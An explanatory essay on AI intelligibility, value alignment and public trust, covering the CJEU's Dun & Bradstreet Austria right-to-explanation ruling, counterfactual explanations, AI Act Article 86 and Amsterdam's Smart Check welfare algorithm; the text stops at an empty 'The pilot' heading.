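# Intelligible AI, local and global values, and public trust

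## What intelligibility, local values and public trust mean

Institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions that officials and clerks used to make alone. Banks use them to score loan applicants. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, describes how governments use them in immigration, social services and security. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt, answer questions for people in many countries at once. Most of the people these systems affect had no part in building or choosing them.

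A recurring view is that the public can trust AI systems only if the people affected can understand them and the systems respect the values of the communities they serve. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) comes close to this position. It adopts the view of Cornelius Ewuoso, who has written on opaque systems in patient care, that explanations are necessary for trust but not sufficient. It also calls for developers to consult communities and record how the values of those consulted were incorporated into the design. Data & Society, an American research institute, holds that "people trust processes they understand and influence", and *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies 16 organisations that link public participation to greater understanding and trust.

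Ethical guidelines for AI do not fully agree about trust. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines. Some require AI to be understandable so that people will trust it. One proposes that, instead of requiring this, we make sure AI fulfils public expectations, and another warns against trusting AI too much.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its model turned forty facts about her into a score that falls below the bank's threshold.

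The bank could respond by publishing everything, including the program code, the model's numerical parameters and a list of the data it learned from. The applicant would still know no more about her refusal than before. Publishing this information is transparency, which means disclosing facts about a system, whether or not the reader can understand them.

Interpretability is the degree to which a specialist can work out how a model produces its outputs. If a model scores a person by adding up points for income, debts and years in the job, an engineer can see which facts lowered the score. If the model is a large neural network, the engineer may not be able to tell, even with access to every parameter.

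The applicant lacks intelligibility, which is the degree to which the people a system affects can understand what it did and why, well enough to act on it or contest it. The bank could write to her that repayments on her existing debts take up too large a share of her income, and say what share it would have accepted, which would give her something to act on. Or the letter might mention a car loan that she paid off in March, in which case she could contest the decision. The bank can write either letter while keeping its code secret. The bank is the system's user, and the applicant is an affected person, meaning someone whose life a system's output changes, whether or not they use the system.

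The literature does not clearly distinguish these terms. In the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, transparency is the most frequent principle, appearing in 73 of 84 documents, but only because the count includes explainability, interpretability, understandability and disclosure. Specialists also confuse the terms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) had to correct its account of the computer scientist Zachary Lipton after publication, because it had presented interpretability as a part of "explainability" when Lipton's general term is "interpretability". *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) comes closest to the usage here. It treats transparency as disclosure and interpretability as a quality of the model that mostly concerns experts and auditors, and it adds a third term, explainability, for what average users can understand.

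In its guidelines on transparency, the Article 29 Working Party, then the European Union's advisory body on data protection, took "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience would understand the information. According to IAPP's *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*, the first version required an organisation to identify its audience and find out how much the average member understood. The final version dropped that sentence and expects the organisation to use what it already knows about the people whose data it collects. Under this test, a bank's letter to loan applicants could count as intelligible even if the applicants whom the bank refuses most often don't understand it.

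Disclosure often fails to make AI systems intelligible. Canada publishes a register of government AI systems, but *Bureaucratic Silences* concludes that the entries give affected people little insight into how decisions are made or how to challenge a harm. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) helps explain why by separating demand from supply. Demand is what a given person needs or has a right to know, and supply is what disclosure rules and explanation software provide. A register can therefore increase supply without meeting any applicant's demand.

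### What an AI system can be aligned with

The second half of the claim concerns values, a topic usually called alignment in technical work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with. They lead to different responses if the same woman types "get me a loan today" to an AI assistant. The right-hand column gives Gabriel's main objection to each.

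| Aligned with her | What the assistant does | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| instructions | takes the first loan on offer, at any rate of interest | literal obedience ruins people, as it did King Midas, who asked that all he touched turn to gold |
| expressed intentions | looks for a loan that she can repay, since she evidently meant that | people can intend harmful things, or lack the facts |
| revealed preferences | sees that she has taken expensive short-term loans before and finds another | the same behaviour fits many different aims, and people who have had little learn to ask for little |
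| informed preferences | picks the loan she would want if she reasoned well and knew the full cost | a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| interests | advises against borrowing if the debt would leave her worse off | what is good for her may wrong somebody else |
| values | helps her within moral limits, and will not hide her other debts from the lender | people disagree about the limits |

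Gabriel chooses the last, proposing principles that let people direct the system within moral limits. Other writers use "alignment" more narrowly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one current usage in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. By that standard, the bank's credit model is aligned because it does what its user, the bank, asks, regardless of the applicant's values.

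If AI is to follow moral principles, somebody must choose them. Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory would not solve this problem. He borrows from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, the observation that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not persuade them all to agree. (Value pluralism makes the further claim that there are several reasonable and conflicting values which cannot be reduced to one.) Whoever built the true theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on everyone who remained unpersuaded. People who disagree need a set of principles that each of them can accept as fair for their own reasons.

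Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for principles that people might already agree on from different starting points, as believers and non-believers may both support human rights. This works best for prohibitions, such as the ban on physical violence. There is less agreement on principles that oblige someone to provide food or health care. The second is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose safety and rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they might also want opportunities for human control and a rule against large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The third is to vote or to combine individual views by some formula, but he notes that every rule for ranking options from individual rankings breaks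 at least one very mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel acknowledges that none of these methods yields a finished list, and he concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical".

### Local values and a global standard

Local values are the moral and social norms of a particular community. According to *Lost in Translation* (2026), they define what people in a given setting regard as acceptable, respectful and beneficial. A global standard is one set of values or rules that applies to a system wherever people use it.

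The term "community" is difficult to apply because one person can belong to several. Amugongo and colleagues define a community as a group with social ties, whether its members share a locality, a religion, an ethnic identity or practices of solidarity. A state, a people and a town all qualify, and a loan applicant can belong to all three. Suppose national law requires lenders to judge each applicant as an individual, her ethnic group regards debt as a family matter and would want her relatives' good name to count, and the town council wants the local bank to favour residents. No credit model can satisfy all of them, so a bank instructed to respect local values would still have to choose whose to follow. In practice the state has the courts and the regulators, so "local values" easily comes to mean national values, and a minority may find its own government's values as foreign as those of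 a company abroad.

Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning AI with the principles of justice that each society endorses, but gives three reasons why this can succeed only up to a point. First, some practices are oppressive even where most people support them, and governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people who live there. Second, decent societies with different principles still come into conflict. Third, advanced AI may prove hard to divide by country, as the internet has. The internet's basic protocols shape how it is used everywhere, despite governments' efforts.

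Global standards have a weakness too, because they usually come from a particular part of the world. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often amounts to alignment with Western ones. The 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected are consistent with this claim. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of them, and African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies. Relativists and universalists disagree about how much values may properly differ, and *Position* (2026) defends a compromise in which everyone shares a fixed set of minimum standards and values may vary beyond them.

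The idea of local values for AI also assumes that engineers can first build a general system and later load whichever values a place prefers. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. He has in mind reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Gabriel suggests that this method may suit moral theories based on maximising something, such as happiness, better than the idea that a person has rights which no gain to others can override. Experiments can test this suggestion.

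*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept an authority as legitimate when it explains its reasons in a form their society trusts. One public may want figures and a published formula, while another may want a named official who will answer questions. If so, what counts as an intelligible explanation depends partly on local values.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Public trust is the willingness of people at large to rely on a system, or to accept its use on them. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls increasing trust a stupid aim. Trust is a response people give, and before giving it they have to judge whether a person or system is trustworthy, which for O'Neill means competent, honest and reliable in a particular respect. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school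 minibus. Similarly, the loan applicant may trust the model to add up her debts correctly but doubt that it treats her part of town fairly, so a general question about whether she "trusts AI" has no good answer.

Trust and trustworthiness can each be present or absent, and O'Neill's examples cover all four combinations. Her sock shop is both trusted and trustworthy. It takes back unwanted socks without asking questions, and she trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her. Bernard Madoff, the American financier who stole his clients' savings, had their trust but did not deserve it. For the reverse case, O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, recalls Cassandra, the prophetess of Troy, who told the truth but was not believed. The shepherd boy who cried wolf ended up neither trusted nor trustworthy, though O'Neill points out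 that his false alarms worked several times at first.

A credit model can be in any of these positions. An accurate model that applicants trust is like the sock shop, while one that comes with polite letters giving made-up reasons is like Madoff. According to *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), people misuse technology they trust too much and don't use technology they trust too little. Warranted trust is trust in something that is actually trustworthy.

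Some philosophers deny that a machine can be an object of trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets out the distinction behind this view, which is that I rely on you when I predict what you will do and trust you when I judge that you ought to do it. A credit model has no motives or obligations, but the bank has both, and on the institutional account of trust people are judging the bank rather than the model. The definition of public trust above refers to willingness to rely, so it does not settle whether a machine can be an object of trust.

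O'Neill argues in her lectures that publishing large amounts of information does little for trust, because people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and check it. Officials who know that everything they write will become public may also distort the truth slightly. This favours intelligibility (the letter) over transparency (the code). But she adds that we don't need trust where we have proof. An applicant who could verify every step of the calculation would not have to trust the bank at all. Intelligibility can therefore support trust only if it lets her catch an error or a lie without letting her verify everything.

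### Two ambiguities in "can trust only if"

The claim that people cannot trust a system which they cannot understand or which offends their values may mean that they will not trust it, or that they would be wrong to. Surveys and observed behaviour are evidence for the first meaning. To judge the second, one needs to know how often the system errs, whom its errors harm, and whether anyone corrects them.

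"Only if" introduces a necessary condition, meaning that trust does not come about without it, whereas a sufficient condition brings trust about by itself. Advocates of explainable AI often start by claiming a necessary condition and end by promising a sufficient one. A single system that people trust without understanding it would show that understanding is not necessary. To show that understanding and respect for people's values are not sufficient, a critic would need a system that has both and that people still reject.

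The claim that intelligibility is necessary for trust looks too strong as a description of what people do. O'Neill observes that nearly everyone drinks tap water and most people take medicines made by the pharmaceutical industry, and few of them could explain how either is made safe. But she cautions that when people cannot opt out, their behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust. If a loan applicant can reach only one bank, applying there doesn't show whether she trusts it. The claim that intelligibility is sufficient for trust looks even weaker, because a clear explanation may reveal that the bank's model marks down everyone from the applicant's district, and she will then trust it less, with good reason.

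It is harder to judge whether intelligibility is necessary if the claim is about when people are right to trust. The applicant might reasonably trust a model she cannot follow because a competent auditor has tested it. A defender of the claim will answer that she then needs grounds for trusting the auditor, and must be able to check those grounds. O'Neill accepts that such chains of checking end somewhere in trust without guarantees, so the disagreement is over how early they may end. Intelligibility is not sufficient here either, because an explanation can be clear but false. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) cites work by Ferrario and Loi on explanations that foster an unjustified belief in a system's trustworthiness. Respect for local values doesn't guarantee that trust is justified either. In a town that looks down on a minority, a credit model with the same prejudice would respect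 local values and might be very widely trusted.

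## A credit refusal in Vienna and the right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, already gives some people a right to something like the letter that the refused loan applicant needed. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person consents, but it must then let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

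Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a regulation but don't create rights on their own. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, noted that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had left the question open in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

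### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The CJEU's judgment of 27 February in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the argument. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, which rated her as not creditworthy.

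CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, even though she had been refused credit.

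In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. That decision was final, but CK still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused to do so on the ground that the company had done enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet owed her. The expert listed four things:

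- the personal data that the company had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had given CK on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. If people with similar data had received very different scores, she would know that the stated formula was not the real one.

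The Vienna court sent its questions to the CJEU in February 2022. It asked how much a company must explain, whether the explanation must let the person check that it is true, and what happens if the company pleads trade secrets or other people's privacy. The CJEU put the case on hold until it had decided SCHUFA, in December 2023. There it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it draws strongly on it. In such cases, a credit agency like Dun & Bradstreet, which was not the company that refused CK, cannot avoid the duty to explain by saying that its client made the decision.

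### What the court requires

The CJEU held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach her result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The company must explain the calculation even if it is complicated.

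Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step in detail satisfies this duty, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The judgment suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU left that decision to the Vienna court because a ruling of this kind interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute.

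The reasoning rests on the right to contest a decision and does not depend on trust. If people do not know why a computer refused them, they cannot say what is wrong with the refusal, and the rights in Article 22 are of little use to them.

Before 2025, it was less clear how personal the explanation had to be. In SCHUFA, according to a summary by the CJEU, the court's legal adviser thought that a company should generally disclose the factors it considers and their weight "on an aggregate level". A company could meet that standard by sending everyone the same letter. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian data protection authority, reads the new judgment more strictly. Two weeks after the ruling, it warned the credit agencies' trade association in a circular that a blanket description will probably not be enough and that the answer must deal with the individual's own case. It also reminded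 the agencies that it can fine them.

### Who sees a trade secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet this definition. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

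The CJEU set out a procedure in its place. A company that believes part of an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court must then weigh the company's interest against the applicant's, case by case, and decide whether she may see all of it or only some. The outcome should not be a refusal to tell her anything. The same procedure covers other people's personal data, including the list of scores that the expert wanted.

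Applicants may therefore depend on an official to check the explanation for them. CK would have to trust the authority instead of the company. This is better for CK, because the authority can see the formula and does not sell contracts. But its officials would need the time and skill to test a scoring system whenever somebody asked.

### The smallest change that crosses the threshold

The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data describes what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which states how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for the GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works.

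Write *x* for the applicant's data, *f(x)* for her score and *t* for the threshold. The company refuses her because *f(x)* < *t*. Let *d(x, x′)* be the distance between her real data and an altered version *x′*. A counterfactual explanation is the *x′* that makes *d(x, x′)* as small as possible while *f(x′)* ≥ *t*. In other words, it is the smallest change to the input that crosses the threshold. To find it, a company can feed altered data into the model and watch the result, so the method does not need an interpretable model. (The alternative is a model that people can read from the start, which Amsterdam tried for welfare applications.)

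Suppose a phone company uses this invented rule, with a threshold of 50:

score = 20 + 2 × years at the address + 1.5 × (monthly income ÷ 100) − 15 × late payments

An applicant has lived at her address for 3 years, earns 1,800 euros a month and has paid late twice. Her score is 20 + 6 + 27 − 30 = 23, so the company refuses her. With no late payments, she would have scored 53. With one late payment and an income of 2,600 euros, she would have scored 50. With both late payments, she would have needed an income of 3,600 euros to reach 50.

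All three statements are true, and the formal definition does not determine which one the company should send. To find the smallest change, the company must decide how to compare euros with late payments. Suppose it counts removing one late payment as a distance of 1, and adding a certain amount of monthly income as the same distance. The table gives the distance of each change for three such amounts of income, with her years at the address held fixed.

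| Altered data | Score | 500 euros = 1 | 900 euros = 1 | 2,000 euros = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no late payments, 1,800 euros | 53 | **2.0** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| one late payment, 2,600 euros | 50 | 2.6 | **1.9** | 1.4 |
| two late payments, 3,600 euros | 50 | 3.6 | 2.0 | **0.9** |

Each change is the smallest in one column. The scoring rule doesn't determine which column is correct, so the company chooses the explanation when it chooses the scale. If the letter mentions only late payments, the applicant will conclude that she has a bad payment record, and if it mentions only income, she will conclude that she is too poor.

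### What a true explanation can leave out

The applicant cannot act on the letter about late payments, because she has already paid late. She could cross the threshold by staying where she is, but that would take another thirteen and a half years if nothing else changed.

Even a change she can make may not work. Say the company tells her that one late payment and an income of 2,600 euros would have been enough. She waits until one of the late payments drops off her record and takes a job paying 2,600 euros in another town. The move resets her years at her address to zero, her score is 44, and the company refuses her again. The letter was accurate, but the result it described depended on her raising her income without changing anything else. It also could not bind the company to keep the same rule or threshold until she reapplied.

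An explanation that mentioned only facts people can change would be less useful for contesting the decision. The expert in Vienna named date of birth and sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet might have used. If a company had to tell a woman that a man with the same record would have passed, she would have strong grounds for a complaint, even though she could do nothing about her sex.

A company can also choose an explanation to avoid complaints. If the two late payments actually belong to another customer with the same name, the applicant's true score is 53 and the company should have accepted her. It could still tell her that an income of 3,600 euros would have been enough. That statement is correct under the company's own rule, but it gives her no reason to check her payment record. The CJEU requires that people be able to understand which data the company used, so an income figure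 alone should fail the test. The GDPR separately entitles them to see and check those data. But a company could put the income figure in the letter and list the late payments among forty other entries in an attachment, and many people would read only the letter.

It is harder still for the applicant to find out whether an explanation is true. Suppose the real rule starts everyone at 30 points and takes 10 away from residents of her district. Her score is still 23 and every row of the table still holds, so none of the three explanations would reveal the deduction. And if the company simply lied about the income it required, she could find out only by earning that much and applying again. CK had an unusual advantage, in that the company sent her an excellent score after a refusal and so contradicted itself. The CJEU held that if the score she saw was not the one behind the refusal, she can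 demand the real one and an explanation of the difference. A more careful company would have told her a consistent story. (Language models raise a similar doubt, because the reasons a model writes out may not be those that produced its answer.)

The expert's list would have solved much of this problem, because CK or someone advising her could have repeated the calculation with the formula, her own values and other people's scores. The CJEU held that a formula is not an explanation, but it did not forbid such disclosure. An applicant who wants to verify a decision may need the formula as well as a letter she can understand.

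Companies have a reason to resist, since even short explanations give the rule away. A competitor who knew that the company used a weighted sum could collect three statements that each put an applicant exactly on the threshold:

- 3 years at the address, 2,600 euros and one late payment
- 3 years, 3,600 euros and two late payments
- 9 years, 1,800 euros and one late payment

It follows from the first two that a late payment cancels out 1,000 euros of monthly income, and from the first and last that six years at an address count as much as 800 euros of monthly income. That is enough to predict every decision the company makes. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary by consumer lawyers, calls the judgment a first step and calls it regrettable that people still have no direct claim to the weights. The law does not give them that claim, but a company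 that follows the CJEU's suggestion will in practice reveal part of the weighting.

### Whether people can use the explanations

Experiments have produced mixed results on how well people understand counterfactual explanations. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) compared them with causal explanations in four experiments with 731 participants. For a refused loan, a causal explanation would be "because you asked for a high amount", and a counterfactual one would be "if you had asked for a lower amount, you would have got it". Participants saw the data that went into an AI system, its decisions and an explanation of each decision, in a familiar subject (alcohol and driving) and an unfamiliar one (chemical safety). They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but these did not help them predict the system's next decisions any more than the causal ones did. The counterfactual explanations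 did help more when participants had to make the decisions themselves.

How helpful people find an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how well they understand the system. A company that tests its letters by asking customers whether the letters are clear could easily overestimate how well those customers understand the decision. But the participants had no stake in the outcome, and predicting a system's next decision is a different task from finding an error in your own file and persuading someone to correct it.

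CK's case is discouraging for anyone who wants to contest a decision. She had a final court ruling in her favour in 2019, and more than five years later European judges were still deciding what the company had to tell her. Few people would go through this for a phone contract worth 120 euros a year. The judgment will save later applicants some of the trouble, and the Datenschutzbehörde has announced that it will apply the judgment at once. But an explanation does not cover the cost of a lawyer or oblige the company to change its decision.

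### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right has a large gap because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may escape it if an employee reads the score and makes a real decision. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, covers many of these cases. Its Article 86 applies to decisions based on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human takes part. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AI that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right.

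Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that the duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make the decision, not on the provider that built it. In a case like CK's, the phone operator would have to explain a score whose workings only the credit agency knows. Other parts of the Act are meant to help by requiring providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output.

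In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postpones the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons for the changes are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

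Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved. Deployers have therefore had a duty to explain since August, but providers need not supply the information for the explanation until the end of 2027.

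In practice, almost nobody may be able to use the right before then. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in use. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system is yet high-risk in law. A claimant could reply that the legislators chose which sections to delay and would have listed Article 86 if they had meant to delay it too. The text supports both readings, but Article 111(2) is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants an explanation of a score from an existing system.

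The GDPR remains the more useful law for CK and others refused by a computer alone, but it may change too. In November 2025, separately from its amendments to the AI Act, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make such decisions easier to justify but keep the right to contest them. The regulation adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, but leaves the GDPR as the CJEU interpreted it in CK's case.

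## Amsterdam's explainable welfare algorithm and the people who rejected it

Amsterdam built a model that people can read directly instead of relying on counterfactual explanations. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), an algorithm to help decide which welfare applications investigators should look into. Before using it on anyone, the department explained it to an advisory council that included welfare recipients. The council asked the city to stop. The city changed the model, tried it on real applications in 2023 and then gave it up.

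### Why the city wanted an algorithm

The Dutch government had used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. In 2020, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts, the District Court of The Hague found SyRI unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

A scandal over childcare benefits did far more damage. Authorities using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare system, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the national government resigned over the affair in 2021. The article is the fullest account of Smart Check by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper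 Trouw, which investigated it together.

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit her home unannounced. The investigation may also delay her payments. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, gave the journalists figures showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

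The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right about a larger share of them. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and the city wanted to find the mistakes before they turned into debts. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

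### How to read the model

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate parts, each of which a person can plot and read:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that an application is worth investigating. The left-hand side rewrites *p* on a scale where the model can add and subtract points. The numbers *x*₁ to *x*₁₅ are 15 facts about the applicant, and *b* is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each *f* with one index is a curve that gives the points for one fact. The last term covers a few pairs of facts, in case one fact matters more or less depending on another. (The method allows such pairs but does not require them.)

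A program learns the curves by starting with flat lines and going through the facts one at a time, many times over, bending each fact's curve slightly to reduce the remaining errors. The phone company's invented rule in the previous section was a simple case in which every curve was a straight line, but these curves can also rise, level off and fall again.

The 15 facts included whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, her total assets and the number of addresses the city had on file for her. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that can stand in for them, such as postal codes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the threshold as a risk score of 0.56. If that score is *p*, the threshold is about 0.24 points on the scale above.

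The points in this table are invented, but a caseworker could read a real case in the same way.

| Part of the sum | Points |
|---|---|
| starting value | −0.30 |
| received welfare before | +0.35 |
| five addresses on file | +0.40 |
| 4,000 euros in assets | +0.10 |
| some income from work | −0.15 |
| the other eleven facts together | −0.10 |
| pair: five addresses and a rented room | +0.05 |
| **total** | **+0.35** |

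A total of 0.35 gives a score of 0.59, so the model flags the application. The five addresses contribute the most to that total. Suppose the curve gives −0.10 for one address and the pair then adds nothing. The total would be −0.20 and the score 0.45, so the model would not flag it. If the applicant saw the table and had in fact lived at only one address, she would know to contest the address count.

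She cannot tell from the table why people with five addresses should be under more suspicion. The curve is based on about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that labelling a case "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective judgement. If investigators had been harder on people who move often, the model would have learned that bias, and the curve would look the same as it does now.

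Applicants also probably would not have seen such a table. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's official entry for Smart Check, staff learned how to use the model's information in their work. But in October 2023, after the pilot, the city was still working out how to tell residents individually that an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them. The GDPR right to an explanation probably did not cover a flag either, because officials checked it and made the final decision. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch national statistics office (CBS), researcher Tessa Cramwinckel found that "explainable" usually means that scientists can explain an algorithm to each other, but not to an ordinary citizen.

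### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council advised the city on work and welfare. It had up to 15 members, who were residents and representatives of interest groups, and was separate from the elected city council. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Smart Check team gave the Participation Council a detailed presentation in late 2021. The team explained the model's purpose, its data and parameters, the tests for bias and how caseworkers' jobs would change, and answered questions. Two more meetings followed.

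In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop, for three reasons:

- **Bias.** The model at that stage used variables such as year of birth, and the Council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- **Personal data.** Only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to the Council's letter, and it found processing everyone's data to catch so few people disproportionate.
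- **Democratic control.** The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

Other advisers, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, had approved the project. The city continued with it, but reduced the number of variables, removing age and others that could lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. The Council stopped taking part.

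Paul de Koning, who managed the project during the pilot, doubts that any version would have won the Council over. He thinks its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, says "we distrusted it from the start", which suggests that the presentation did not create the distrust. But she also says the Council wanted to know whether the system would help or hurt her. A presentation about curves and parameters could not settle that, and the city did not yet know the answer.

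### Four ways to count a wrong flag

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The results, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

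How unfair this is depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| share of those flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

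Three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the second row is worse for Dutch applicants because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the third measure because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal share of that harm.

No adjustment could have made all four rows equal between the two groups unless it eliminated wrong flags entirely. The third row is the first multiplied by the second, so if the first two were equal, the third would be too. But the third row is also the fourth multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate, which was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others, based on these figures. The fourth row would therefore have to differ. Someone has to decide which inequality matters least. An explainable model makes that choice easier to see, but its curves don't determine which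 option is right.

The city then changed how much weight each case carried in the model's training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups contribute 50. Swapping the two weights for the remaining applicants also balances the groups among people with nothing to investigate. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs that someone should be investigated.

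By the city's measure, the new weights worked. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the new weights widened the gap. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that a model could be fair to migrants overall but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to find.

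### The pilot

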